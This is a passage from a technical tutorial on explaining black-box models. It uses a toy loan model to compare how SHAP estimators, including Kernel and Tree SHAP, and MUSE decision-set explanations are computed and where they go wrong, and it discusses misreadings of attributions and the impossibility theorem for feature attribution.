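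The first row is also the average of eight explanations, each using one type as the only background. The job gets 0 against the four types who also have a stable job, 0.40 against the two with low debt but no job, and 0.20 against the two with neither, for an average of 0.15 across the eight. An applicant who wants to know why she did worse than successful applicants needs a background of approved cases, because the whole population includes many people the bank turned down.

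### Kernel SHAP

The formula gives weight to every subset of the features, and M features have 2^M subsets. The loan calculation took 64 runs of the model, one for each of the eight subsets with each of the eight background cases. With 30 features, there are more than a billion subsets, and the program would have to run the model on every background case for each subset.

Kernel SHAP estimates the attributions from a sample of subsets by fitting a linear surrogate model, as LIME does. Lundberg and Lee looked for a kernel that would make LIME's regression return Shapley values, and found that the weight of a subset has to be

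π(S) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) · |S| · (M − |S|) ]

where C(M, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. There is no penalty for complexity, so Ω = 0. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces the surrogate to match both the base value and the prediction. Charnes and colleagues had published an equivalent regression in econometrics in 1988, as Lundberg and Lee acknowledge.

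LIME gives the most weight to perturbations that keep most of the case. The Shapley kernel gives the most weight to the smallest and largest subsets of known features. With ten features, a subset of one has the same weight as a subset of nine, and 70 times the weight of a subset of five. Small subsets show what a feature does almost alone, and large ones show what it adds to nearly all the others.

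In the loan example, all six subsets between the empty and the full set have the same weight. The best linear surrogate that meets the two constraints has coefficients of 0.15 for job, 0.15 for debt and 0.10 for history, which are exactly the values Shapley's formula gives. This surrogate gives 0.55 when only the job is known, while the true average is 0.50, and no linear surrogate could reproduce all eight averages. The regression still returns exact Shapley values here because it uses every subset.

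LIME's default settings gave the same applicant 0.23 for job, 0.23 for debt and 0.20 for history. These values differ from SHAP's mostly because LIME measures the change when a feature switches off, while SHAP measures the change from the average over the background. If the only background applicant has no job, high debt and a short history, SHAP gives each feature 0.20, and so does LIME with a very wide kernel. They agree because the model has no interactions among more than two features. LIME's surrogate still scores the applicant at 0.70 instead of the model's 0.80, so it lacks local accuracy.

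Using every subset would save no computation, so the program samples subsets, and its answer varies each time. The regression uses each run of the model to estimate all the attributions. Methods that estimate marginal contributions directly use each run for at most two, as Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) point out in *PolySHAP*. Lundberg and Lee compared the approaches on two decision trees, one using all ten of its features and the other using three of 100, with 200 repeated estimates at each sample size. Kernel SHAP needed fewer runs of the model than direct sampling to reach the same accuracy.

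Another way to save runs is to assume that interactions are limited. Pelegrina, Duarte and Grabisch (2022), in *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values*, fit a surrogate that allows interactions among at most k features at a time. With 20 features and k = 2, the surrogate has 210 unknowns instead of about a million. The assumption is true of the loan model, but an analyst usually can't check it for a real black box.

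### Tree SHAP

If the model consists of decision trees, a program can use their structure to avoid going through the subsets one by one. Lundberg and colleagues first describe a slow way to find v(S) for one tree. The program follows the case's answer when a question is about a known feature, but when the feature is unknown, it takes both branches and weights their results by the share of training cases that went each way.

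Suppose a tree for the loan model splits on job first, and we know only that debt is low. Half of the training cases have no stable job and score 0.2 or 0.4, for an average of 0.3. The other half have a stable job, so they reach a split on debt. There we follow the low-debt branch to scores of 0.6 or 0.8, for an average of 0.7. The two halves average 0.5, which matches the table.

Doing this for every subset takes time proportional to T·L·2^M, where T is the number of trees and L is the largest number of leaves in a tree. Tree SHAP instead goes through each tree once and tracks what share of the subsets of each size would reach each branch. The sizes matter because Shapley's weights depend on them. This takes time proportional to T·L·D², where D is the depth of the deepest tree. Linearity lets the program add up the results for the separate trees. A model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and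 100 features took 0.08 seconds to explain.

*Tree SHAP* can refer to either of two value functions. The path-dependent version uses the training shares stored in the tree and needs no background data. The background version, which *Woodelf++* (2026) calls Background SHAP, fills in the unknown features as the loan calculation did. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) notes that this can take a lot of computation with a large background. A program that handles each pair of an explained case and a background case separately needs 10 million steps for 10,000 cases and a background of 1,000. According to *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025), a 2023 algorithm made the computation grow with the sum of the two numbers instead of their product. The path-dependent version has also become faster. Linear TreeShap, which *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) describes, takes time proportional to a tree's number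 of leaves times its depth.

### When exact computation is feasible

Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, proved that when features are independent, computing SHAP values is about as hard as computing the model's average output. Subtracting all the SHAP values from the prediction gives the average. Conversely, they showed how to recover the SHAP values by computing the model's average under several slightly different distributions and solving a set of linear equations.

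The average is easy to compute for linear regressions and decision trees. For a linear regression, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between the case's value and the feature's average value. But for the probability from a logistic regression, the problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. No known algorithm solves such problems in a manageable time as the number of features grows. The log-odds of the same logistic regression are linear, so an analyst can explain those instead using the simple formula.

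Marzouk and colleagues extended these results to more value functions and models. The table shows the cases that matter most in practice, where the distribution is an actual dataset.

| Model | Baseline or interventional SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision tree, tree ensemble that outputs a number | feasible | hard |
| Tree ensemble that outputs a class by majority vote | hard | hard |

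They also found that computing exact SHAP values for neural networks is hard in many settings, even with the baseline version. "Hard" describes how the worst-case computing time grows with the size of the problem, so it does not rule out exact values for a small model or good estimates for a large one.

These results also limit the sense in which Tree SHAP is exact. The 2018 paper presents its values as exact conditional SHAP values. Van den Broeck and colleagues give a counterexample for a later version of the algorithm, and *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (2021) also calls that version incorrect. Van den Broeck and colleagues also prove that computing conditional SHAP on a dataset is #P-hard, so a fast correction is unlikely to exist. Path-dependent Tree SHAP computes exact Shapley values for its own way of filling in unknown features. The background version computes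 exact interventional SHAP values for its background data.

### Better estimates from fewer runs

Most recent work on models other than trees aims to get more accurate estimates from the same number of runs. Leverage SHAP (2025) keeps Kernel SHAP's regression but changes how it samples subsets. *RelShap* (2026) explains that Leverage SHAP fixes how many subsets of each size to draw and treats all subsets of the same size alike. In the standard version of Leverage SHAP, every size is equally likely, whereas Kernel SHAP samples in proportion to the kernel and so draws more very small and very large subsets. Leverage SHAP also has a proof of how many samples are enough for a given accuracy.

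A simpler improvement is to sample each subset together with its complement, the set of all the other features. Researchers had known for years that this helps, and Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why. In Shapley's formula, a subset and its complement always have equal and opposite weights, so only the difference between their values matters. For the job in the loan example, with J, D and H for the three features,

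φ(J) = ⅓[v(JDH) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(JD) − v(H)] + ⅙[v(JH) − v(D)] + ⅓[v(J) − v(DH)]

The four differences are 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and −0.10, which again give 0.15. Anything that raises v by the same amount for a subset and its complement has no effect on the answer, and sampling each subset with its complement cancels it out.

PolySHAP adds products of features to Kernel SHAP's linear surrogate so that the surrogate can represent interactions. Its creators proved that Kernel SHAP with paired subsets already gives the same estimates as a surrogate that includes every product of two features. PolySHAP therefore improves on paired Kernel SHAP only when it includes products of three or more features, and 100 features have 161,700 products of three. OddSHAP, the estimator from the paper on complements, fits boosted trees to the sampled subsets to find which interactions matter, then includes only those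 in its regression.

Its creators compared eleven estimators on eight problems, with about 100 evaluations of v per feature. The table gives the average squared error for four of the estimators on three of the problems, and their average rank over all eight problems.

| Estimator | Film reviews, 14 tokens (×10⁻⁵) | Health survey, 79 features (×10⁻⁵) | Crime data, 101 features | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
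| Permutation sampling | 62 | 350 | 2.7 | 5.62 |
| Leverage SHAP | 7.7 | 62 | 0.75 | 3.25 |
| RegressionMSR | 3.1 | 24 | 0.56 | 2.62 |
| OddSHAP | 4.6 | 5.8 | 0.13 | 1.50 |

OddSHAP had the lowest error on the four problems with 60 or more features, but another method beat it on each of the four smaller ones. RegressionMSR uses boosted trees as its surrogate. The PolySHAP paper points out that this gives it an advantage in tests where the model being explained is also tree-based. OddSHAP may share some of that advantage, because it uses boosted trees to choose its interactions.

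All of these methods decide how to sample before they see any results. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses each new pair of subsets based on the earlier results. It keeps a statistical model of v that includes its uncertainty, and evaluates the pair that should most reduce the uncertainty about the attributions. An earlier version of this approach could take hours or days, and ShapleyOG cuts the extra computation by a factor of up to 1,634. On average, it beats the non-adaptive methods in the same total time if one evaluation takes at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand evaluations are enough. For a fast model, it is better to spend the time on more evaluations.

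A more accurate estimator only gets closer to the Shapley values of whatever value function v the analyst chose. If the background data is unsuitable, more samples will make the estimates more precise but won't correct the error the background introduces.

### Tokens in a prompt

A user of a language model may want to know which parts of a prompt led to an answer. The players are then the prompt's tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the output has to be a number, such as the log-probability of the answer. SHAP also requires a choice of what to put in place of a missing token.

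Prompts can contain thousands of tokens, far more features than most tables have. The film reviews in the tests above were 14-token excerpts, and the model was DistilBERT, a small language model trained to recognise positive and negative reviews. Calculating exact SHAP values for one excerpt requires evaluating 16,384 subsets of its tokens. At 100 evaluations per token, even an estimate for a 1,000-token prompt would take 100,000 runs of the model.

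*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier methods for finding interactions are limited to about 20 inputs. SPEX handles about 1,000 by assuming that only a few of the possible interactions matter. On long inputs, it reproduced the language model's outputs up to 20% more faithfully than methods that give each input a single number. It returns interactions, however, rather than a list of Shapley values.

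*TokenShapley* (2025) computes Shapley values for tokens without sampling, by using a nearest-neighbour model that predicts the next token from similar stored passages. The values are exact for that model, but how well they explain the language model depends on how closely the two models agree.

### From single predictions to a global plot

To make the usual global SHAP plot, the analyst explains many cases and ranks the features by the average absolute value of their attributions. Without the absolute values, positive and negative attributions would cancel out. If the explained cases are also the background, the signed averages add up to zero over all the features, because the average prediction equals the base value.

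For the loan model, with all eight types as both the cases and the background, the attributions of job and debt depend on each other:

| Stable job (J) | Low debt (D) | Job's attribution | Debt's attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.15 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

History gets a SHAP value of 0.10 if it is long and −0.10 if it is short. The average absolute value is 0.10 for all three features, so a global plot would show three bars of the same length. A reader could not tell from the plot that job and debt interact, that history affects the score independently of them, or that history never changes a decision. If the analyst explained the decision instead of the score, the bars for job and debt would be 0.25 and the bar for history would be zero.

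The average can also hide a large effect on a small group. A feature that moves 1% of predictions by 0.50 and has no effect on the rest has an average of 0.005, so it ranks below a feature that moves every prediction by 0.01, even if the 1% are all patients with the same rare disease.

Lundberg and colleagues proposed other displays that keep more of this information. A summary plot shows a dot for every case, so rare large effects remain visible. A dependence plot shows one feature's attributions against its values. For the loan model, applicants with a stable job would appear at two heights, 0.05 and 0.15, so the analyst could see that the job's effect depends on another feature.

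SHAP interaction values separate each feature's own effect from its interactions with other features. Suppose an applicant scores 0.8, which is 0.40 above the base value. Job, debt and history each contribute 0.10 on their own, and the interaction between job and debt contributes the remaining 0.10. For trees, computing interaction values takes about M times as long as computing the ordinary attributions, where M is the number of features.

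## Producing a MUSE explanation

The global SHAP plot of the loan model has three bars of equal length, so it doesn't show that a stable job matters only when debt is low. A MUSE explanation can show this because it consists of if-then rules for separate groups of cases. To produce one, an analyst collects a dataset of cases labeled by the black box, generates a large pool of candidate rules, and searches the pool for a small set that reproduces the labels.

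### Two-level decision sets

Lakkaraju and colleagues define a two-level decision set as a collection of rules of the form (q, s, c). The subspace descriptor q is the outer if-clause, which selects a group of cases. The inner if-clause s selects some of the cases in that group, and c is the label assigned to them. Each if-clause consists of one or more conditions, such as "age ≥ 50", joined by "and". When several rules share a descriptor, it appears once in the explanation, with the inner rules underneath.

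The rules form a decision set, which has no order, so a reader can understand each rule on its own. In a decision list, a chain of "if … else if …", a rule applies only when none of the rules above it apply, so a reader has to work through those first. But in a decision set, a case may satisfy no rule, or more than one. If it satisfies none, it gets a default label, the black box's most common label among the training cases that no rule covers. If it satisfies several, it gets the label from the rule that agrees with the black box most often.

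Joining q and s with "and" turns a two-level rule set into a flat one, so the outer level does not let the rules express anything new. Lakkaraju, Kamar, Caruana and Leskovec argue in their 2017 paper on BETA, the precursor of MUSE, that the nesting makes explanations more compact. The nesting also lets users specify which groups they care about.

### From labelled cases to candidate rules

MUSE takes a dataset whose features people can understand, such as age or smoking, and the label that the black-box model assigns to each case. It does not use the true outcomes.

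Lakkaraju and colleagues next use Apriori, a standard algorithm for finding conditions that often occur together, to collect clauses that could appear in a rule. They keep every clause that is true of at least 1% of cases, or about 330 of the roughly 33,000 patients in their dataset. Apriori can skip any combination that includes a condition below this threshold, because a clause can't be true of more cases than any of its parts.

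By default, the outer and inner clauses come from the same list. If the user names features of interest, MUSE drops any outer clause that uses other features, but the inner clauses can still use any feature. For example, a doctor who names exercise and smoking gets groups such as smokers who don't exercise.

Every combination of an outer clause, an inner clause and a label is a candidate rule. The loan model's three yes/no features give 26 clauses, so there are 26 × 26 × 2 = 1,352 candidates. If the user names debt, the only possible outer clauses are "debt is low" and "debt is high", which leaves 2 × 26 × 2 = 104 candidates.

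Selecting clauses by frequency has drawbacks. Zhang and Gionis (2020), in *Diverse Rule Sets*, criticise the same step in Interpretable Decision Sets (IDS), an earlier method that produces flat rule sets. Frequent clauses tend to capture common, uninteresting patterns and may not help separate one label from another. With a threshold of 1%, no clause can pick out a disease that affects one patient in 200, even if the model treats those patients very unusually. Lowering the threshold lets in smaller groups but can make the number of candidate clauses explode.

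### The objective and the caps

MUSE scores a set of rules on five counts.

| Count | What it measures | Better if |
|---|---|---|
| Predicates | conditions in all the rules, with a shared descriptor counted once per rule | low |
| Feature overlap | features found in both a descriptor and an inner clause, over all pairs of the two | low |
| Rule overlap | cases that satisfy two rules at once, over all pairs of rules | low |
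| Cover | cases that satisfy at least one rule | high |
| Disagreement | cases to which a rule gives a different label from the black box, added up over the rules | low |

The search maximises

λ₁(P − predicates) + λ₂(O − feature overlap) + λ₃(O′ − rule overlap) + λ₄ · cover + λ₅(F − disagreement)

The λs are weights. P, O, O′ and F are constants large enough to keep every bracket from going negative. If N is the number of cases, W is the largest number of conditions in any clause, and K is the number of outer clauses times the number of inner clauses, then P = 2WK, O = WK, O′ = NK² and F = NK.

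MUSE limits the size of an explanation with three caps, which the paper's experiments set at 20 rules, seven conditions per clause and five different descriptors. The cap of seven applies to the outer and inner clauses separately, so one rule could have up to 14 conditions.

To set the weights, Lakkaraju and colleagues hold back 5% of the data and start every weight at 100. They lower one weight at a time until the rules cover less than 95% of the held-back cases, more than 5% of those cases satisfy several rules, or agreement with the black box falls to 85% or below. Tuning may be harder than it sounds, since *GLOBE-CE* (2023) describes an objective of the same type, with only three adjustable weights, as very difficult to tune.

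### The loan model, with debt as the feature of interest

Suppose 8,000 people apply for a loan, 1,000 of each type, and the user names debt as the feature of interest. Four rules describe the bank's decisions:

- If debt is low:
  - if the job is stable, approve
  - if the job is not stable, deny
- If debt is high:
  - if the job is stable, deny
  - if the job is not stable, deny

The rules match the decision for all eight types of applicant, so fidelity is 8/8. Every applicant satisfies exactly one rule, which gives full cover and no overlap.

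Credit history is missing from the rules because it affects only the score, never the decision. But a feature can appear in the rules without affecting the label. The job appears under high debt only because each inner clause must have at least one condition, and splitting that group by credit history would have scored just as well. To see whether a feature matters within a group, a reader has to check whether the labels differ between the rules in that group.

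A user who suspects that history matters can name it as the feature of interest. The explanation then has six rules, three for applicants with a long history and the same three for those with a short one, which shows that history does not affect the decisions. The three rules are to approve if the job is stable and debt is low, to deny if the job is stable and debt is high, and to deny if the job is not stable.

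The default label can raise fidelity even when the rules cover few applicants. The first of the four rules covers only a quarter of them, but by itself it would match the model on all eight types of applicant, because everyone else gets the default label "deny". With no rules, the default label would match the model on six of the eight types. The disagreement count ignores these default labels, so a fidelity figure should always be reported with the share of cases that the rules cover.

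The weights need tuning for each dataset because cover, disagreement and rule overlap grow with the number of cases, while the other two counts do not. In the example, with every weight equal to 1, the four rules gain 8,000 points for cover and lose 8 for their conditions. If the dataset contained one applicant of each type, the same rules would gain 8 and lose 8, scoring no better than an empty set.

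### The search

Checking every possible set of 20 rules is infeasible, so MUSE uses a local search. It starts with the best single rule and repeatedly looks for a change that raises the objective by more than a tiny fraction. A change can delete a rule, or add a rule and remove up to three others. When no change raises the objective enough, MUSE stores the current set, removes the rules in that set from the pool and starts again. It runs this search four times and returns the best result.

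For the 8,000 applicants, with equal weights, the best single rule is "if debt is high: if debt is high, deny", which repeats its condition but covers 4,000 people. Adding the two low-debt rules completes the explanation. The result ties with the four rules above because it has two fewer conditions but two feature overlaps, since the inner clause about debt overlaps with both descriptors. To avoid the repetition, an analyst can exclude debt from the inner clauses before the search.

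The search can take a long time. In *Global Counterfactual Explanations*, Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni (2022) implemented AReS, a later method that uses the same search to find changes that would reverse a model's decisions. On one credit dataset, a single setting produced 119,708 candidates. Evaluating them one by one took five minutes, but the search itself was the bottleneck. By reducing the pool first, Ley and colleagues achieved in under five minutes results that had taken the original method 45 minutes on that dataset and over 18 hours on another. AReS combines three clauses in each candidate, so its pools grow faster than those of MUSE, but the pool size in both methods depends on how many clauses Apriori returns.

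### Does the guarantee hold?

Lakkaraju and colleagues claim that the search always reaches at least about one fifth of the highest possible value of the objective. They rely on a theorem in *Non-monotone Submodular Maximization under Matroid and Knapsack Constraints* (Lee, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2009). With k constraints, the theorem guarantees 1/(k + 2 + 1/k + ε) of the maximum, where ε can be arbitrarily small. The three caps make k = 3, which gives about 0.19.

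The theorem requires a submodular objective and constraints that are each a matroid. An objective is submodular if adding a rule to a set never raises the objective by more than adding the same rule to a smaller set contained in it. A matroid allows the empty set and every subset of an allowed set. It also has an exchange property, meaning that if one allowed set has more members than another, the smaller set can gain at least one new member from the larger and still be allowed.

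MUSE fails both requirements. The argument here comes from checking the paper's definitions, and no published correction seems to exist.

The cap on descriptors lacks the exchange property. Suppose the cap is one. The set {(q₁, s₁, c)} is allowed, and so is the larger set {(q₂, s₁, c), (q₂, s₂, c)}. Adding either rule from the second set to the first would give it two descriptors, which breaks the cap. The same happens with the paper's cap of five if the smaller set has five rules with five different descriptors and the larger has six rules that share a sixth descriptor. The paper works through the proof for the cap on the number of rules, which is a matroid, and says the other two caps behave similarly. That is true of the cap on width, which only removes some candidates from the pool. The cap on descriptors has no effect if the user's features give five descriptors or fewer, as debt does,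 because no set can then exceed it.

The objective is not submodular because of how it counts feature overlap. In the loan search, adding "if debt is low: if the job is not stable, deny" to a set containing only the first rule raises the objective by 1,997. If the other low-debt rule is also in the set, adding the same rule raises it by 1,998. The descriptor "debt is low" overlaps with the first rule's inner clause, and the objective penalizes that overlap only once, when the descriptor first appears.

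One way to repair both faults is to count overlap only within each rule and set the descriptors in advance. Even then, the guarantee would ensure little about the quality of the rules, because of the constants in the objective.

Every term in the objective except cover is highest when there are no rules. Adding rules to the empty set can therefore raise the objective by at most λ₄N. The constant F already gives the empty set λ₅NK, so if λ₄ and λ₅ are equal, the empty set reaches at least K/(K + 1) of the maximum.

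In the loan example, K is 52, so this is at least 98%. With all the constants included and every weight equal to 1, the empty set scores 22,048,468 and the best set scores 22,056,460. The empty set therefore reaches 99.96% of the maximum, as do the four rules with every label reversed. The guarantee would exclude the empty set only if the weight on cover were more than 225 times the weight on disagreement. If the pool had 100 outer and 100 inner clauses, that ratio would have to exceed 43,000.

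*Beyond Individualized Recourse* (Rawal and Lakkaraju, 2020), which introduced AReS, uses smaller constants based on the caps. Even so, with a cap of 20 rules and equal weights, an empty set would reach at least 95% of the maximum. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020), which adapts rule sets to hold up better when the data shift, also adds a large constant to keep its objective from going negative. It limits only the number of items in a set, so it does not have the problem with descriptors.

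The search may still find good rules, but the evidence for their quality has to come from measuring fidelity, cover and overlap on data.

### The 2019 experiments

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested MUSE on records of about 86,000 bail defendants, 21,000 high-school students and 33,000 patients, some with a diagnosis of depression. They used it to explain several kinds of model but gave detailed results only for a five-layer neural network trained on the depression data. They compared MUSE with IDS, with Bayesian Decision Lists (BDL), and with a version of LIME that fits rules, rather than a linear model, around each case. IDS and BDL normally learn from true outcomes, so the researchers gave them the network's labels instead.

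MUSE and IDS were about equally good at achieving high fidelity with few rules, but MUSE's rules were shorter for the same fidelity. With an average of 10 conditions per rule, MUSE matched about 80% of the network's labels, while the other methods needed at least 20 conditions per rule to do as well. The 2017 paper gives about 85% for the same rule length in what looks like the same comparison. A rule with 10 conditions is much harder to read than the rules for the loan model.

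The rules from both MUSE and IDS covered 95% to 98% of cases, with overlap between 1% and 2%. The high cover is partly a result of tuning, because the researchers chose weights with the aim of covering at least 95% of cases. *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* (Antony, Sankaran and colleagues, 2026) reports that IDS rules covered only 35% of test cases on average. That study used different datasets, took candidate rules from ensembles of decision trees, and tested IDS as a standalone classifier. Still, a method with an objective close to that of MUSE can leave most cases to the default label.

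Another test simulated users by choosing features of interest at random 100 times. The researchers modified IDS and BDL to split the data by every combination of those features' values and learn separate rules for each part. At the same fidelity, MUSE used 22% fewer rules than the modified IDS and 38% fewer than the modified BDL, and its rules were 18% and 26% shorter, respectively. MUSE had an advantage because it could choose which groups to describe, while the other two had to describe every combination.

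In the first user study, 33 people each saw an explanation from MUSE, IDS or BDL and answered five questions. In one, they had to say whether they could be sure from the explanation that a 65-year-old woman was healthy and, if not, what else would have to be true. Another 11 people answered the same questions using MUSE explanations customised to each question. For a question about a patient who smoked and didn't exercise, for example, the features of interest were smoking and exercise.

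| Explanation | Correct answers | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| MUSE | 94.5% | 160 seconds |
| IDS | 89.2% | 231 seconds |
| BDL | 83.7% | 369 seconds |
| MUSE, customised | 98.3% | 78 seconds |

The differences in accuracy amount to very few answers. If the 33 people were split evenly, each group gave 55 answers, and the MUSE group got about three more right than the IDS group. The differences in time are larger. The customised explanations halved the average time, but the researchers had chosen the right features for each question, which real users would have to do themselves.

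These studies tested whether people understood the rules. The researchers marked an answer correct if it followed from the explanation, even if the neural network would have predicted something else for that patient. A person could therefore answer every question correctly and still be wrong about the network wherever the rules didn't match its predictions.

The studies also do not show that people understand MUSE explanations better than LIME ones. Lakkaraju and colleagues had planned to compare how well people could answer questions about groups of patients using each method, but early discussions suggested that this would be almost impossible with LIME, which does not specify where each local explanation applies. They instead showed 12 people both kinds of explanation and asked which they would rather use for such questions. All 12 chose MUSE, which is designed to describe groups, but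 none of them had to answer any questions with it.

### What the rules leave out

MUSE uses only the labels, so its explanation depends on the bank's approval threshold as well as on the model. If the bank raised its threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, it would approve only applicants with a stable job, low debt and a long credit history. Credit history would then appear in the rules, although the formula for the score had not changed. An analyst who needs to explain the score itself has to divide it into bands and treat each band as a label, or use a different method.

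The rules also need features that a person can understand, because a condition on one pixel or on one number in a word embedding would mean nothing to a user. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest using image patches as features, as LIME does, but leave this for future work.

The dataset determines both the candidate clauses and the measured fidelity. At the branch where every customer has either all three good features or none, the rules "if the history is long, approve" and "if the history is short, deny" have perfect fidelity and full cover. MUSE does not generate new applicants to test these rules, so it cannot detect that history is a proxy for job and debt. High fidelity on one dataset does not guarantee high fidelity on another. An analyst can add cases to the dataset, label them with the black box and run the search again, but must choose which combinations of features to add.

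### Later methods for groups

AReS changes the inner rules from descriptions into advice. Each rule names a group, a current state and a change that should lead to the result the person wants. For the loan model, one rule is "if debt is low: if the job is not stable, get a stable job". Rawal and Lakkaraju also account for how hard each change is, which they estimate by asking experts to compare features in pairs. Officials can then check whether the model requires harder changes from one group than from another.

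Antony and colleagues keep ordinary flat rules but replace the weighted objective. Their method maximises cover within limits the user sets on the number of rules, their length, their accuracy and how much any two can overlap. These limits are easier to choose than the weights in MUSE because each has a plain meaning. Antony and colleagues recognise that the overlap limit is not a matroid, so they designed a separate algorithm for it. Their method learns from true outcomes, but it could learn from a black box's labels, as IDS did in the MUSE experiments.

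Other methods give each group a set of numbers instead of rules. *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations*, by Natesan Ramamurthy, Vinzamuri and colleagues, builds a tree from the results of a local method such as LIME, with single cases at the bottom and larger groups further up. *Learning Groupwise Explanations for Black-Box Models*, by Gao, Wang and colleagues, describes GIME, which fits a linear model to the black box's output in each of a fixed number of groups, and learns the groups and the models together. For a classifier, GIME fits the predicted probabilities, so it keeps information that MUSE discards. A test on film reviews compared GIME with LIME but not with MUSE. GIME's explanations predicted the black box's label for 77% of unseen reviews, compared with 67% for LIME explanations chosen by submodular pick.

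Bo, Hao and Lim (2024) object in *Incremental XAI* that MUSE can use different features in different groups, which makes the groups harder to compare and remember. They fit one linear model to typical cases and explain unusual cases as adjustments to it. In their example, each bathroom adds $17,000 to the price of a house, plus another $51,000 if the house is large. Their method makes explanations easier to remember, but it works best when the same features matter in all cases.

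A simpler approach is to average the SHAP values of each group's members, but the model's behaviour outside the group then affects the result. In the loan model, SHAP gave the job 0.05 or −0.05 even for applicants with high debt, because some of the background applicants had low debt. *CohEx* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by recalculating the attributions with only the group's own members as the background. It then regroups the cases and repeats both steps until the grouping stops improving.

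If debt defines the groups, this calculation gives the job a value of 0 when debt is high, and 0.20 or −0.20 when debt is low. History gets 0.10 or −0.10 in both groups. These are the amounts that the four MUSE rules leave out. But CohEx normally defines a group by its centre and assigns each case to the nearest centre, so a user may not be able to describe a group as briefly as "debt is low".

The MUSE paper doesn't link to code, unlike the papers by Gao and colleagues and by Meng and colleagues, and there seems to be no maintained public package for MUSE like those for LIME and SHAP. An analyst will probably have to implement MUSE from the paper's pseudocode. A shallow decision tree fitted to the black box's labels is easier to produce and also gives rules that never overlap, but it has to cover every case and apply the same first split to all of them.

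## Reading the three outputs for one decision

The applicant with a stable job, low debt and a long credit history scores 0.8 and gets her loan. The table shows what LIME, SHAP and MUSE produce for her. LIME runs with its default settings, SHAP uses all eight types of applicant as the background, and the MUSE rules treat debt as the feature of interest.

| | LIME | SHAP | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
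| Output | job 0.23, debt 0.23, history 0.20 | base value 0.40, job 0.15, debt 0.15, history 0.10 | if debt is low: if the job is stable, approve |
| Question answered | How much does each feature add to the score, on average, in cases like hers? | How does her score come to differ from the average? | Which applicants does the model approve? |
| Unit | points of score | points of score | a label |
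| Comparison point | altered copies of her case without the feature | the average over the background data | applicants who fall under other rules |
| Scope | her case and a neighbourhood set by the kernel width | her case | everyone in the dataset who meets the conditions |
| A sentence it supports | "In cases like hers, a stable job adds 0.23 on average." | "She scores 0.40 above average, and her job's share of that is 0.15." | "The model approves everyone with low debt and a stable job." |

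LIME's and SHAP's numbers are both in points of score, but they don't measure the same thing because the two methods use different comparison points. Neither method's number for the job is how many points her score would drop if she lost it.

### What a change would do

To find that amount, a bank employee can change one feature in the applicant's record and run the model again.

| Change | Effect on score | LIME weight | SHAP value | New decision |
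|---|---|---|---|---|
| She loses her stable job | −0.40 | 0.23 | 0.15 | deny |
| Her debt becomes high | −0.40 | 0.23 | 0.15 | deny |
| She loses her long history | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | approve |

Half of the background applicants share each good feature, but doubling every SHAP value to allow for this would correct only the value for history. The value for the job would be 0.30, when the true loss is 0.40. LIME's value for history is correct, but its value for the job is much too low because its default neighbourhood includes many applicants with high debt.

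The SHAP values also make history look two-thirds as important as the job, but it is half as important for the score and doesn't matter for the decision.

A feature with a small attribution can still determine the decision. When the only background case was a declined applicant who also had a stable job, the approved applicant's job got a SHAP value of zero, but she would lose the loan without that job.

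Declined applicants have more reason to ask for an explanation, and they can easily draw the wrong lesson from it. A man with no stable job, high debt and a long history scores 0.4 and is declined. Neither getting a stable job nor paying off his debt would change his score on its own, but doing both would add 0.40 and get him the loan. With all eight types as the background, SHAP gives −0.05 to his job status, −0.05 to his debt and 0.10 to his history. He might wrongly conclude from these values that a stable job alone would raise his score a little.

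An attribution can be negative even when the feature raises the applicant's score, so its sign is not reliable advice about what to change. The section on LIME used a different model, in which a stable job adds 0.1 to the score when debt is low and subtracts 0.3 when debt is high. For an applicant with a stable job and low debt, SHAP gives the job zero and LIME gives it −0.07 at the default width, although losing the job would lower her score by 0.1. If the penalty at high debt were 0.5, the SHAP value too would be negative, at −0.025.

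The four MUSE rules predict the new decision correctly for all three changes in the table, because they match the model on all eight types. Rules that fit a narrower dataset can predict the wrong decision after such a change. At the branch where every customer has either all three good features or none, "if the history is long, approve" fits every record. If an approved customer there lost her job, the rule would still give "approve", but her score would be 0.4 and the model would deny her.

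Readers can also confuse percentage points with percentages. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains a heart-disease prediction whose SHAP values add up to −0.19, and describes the patient's risk as about 36% lower than average. Both figures are right because the patient's predicted risk is about 34% and the average is about 53%, a difference of 19 percentage points, or 36% of the average.

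### The impossibility theorem for feature attribution

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a broad class of models, no way of reading attributions, however careful, is guaranteed to avoid these mistakes.

The simplest case is a model that uses only one feature, such as income. SHAP then gives income the whole difference between the applicant's score and the average score. If she scores 0.6 and the average is 0.4, income gets 0.2. Earning slightly more might raise her score under one model with these two scores and lower it under another. SHAP gives income 0.2 in both cases, so she can't tell from the attribution which model she faces.

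The theorem extends this to models with many features. It covers every attribution method that has the properties Bilodeau and colleagues call completeness and linearity. Completeness, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy, means that the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average. Linearity means that when the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks.

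The theorem also makes two assumptions. First, the feature must be continuous near the case, and some of the background data must lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about. Second, the set of possible models must include functions that behave near the case in any way the user wants to test and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

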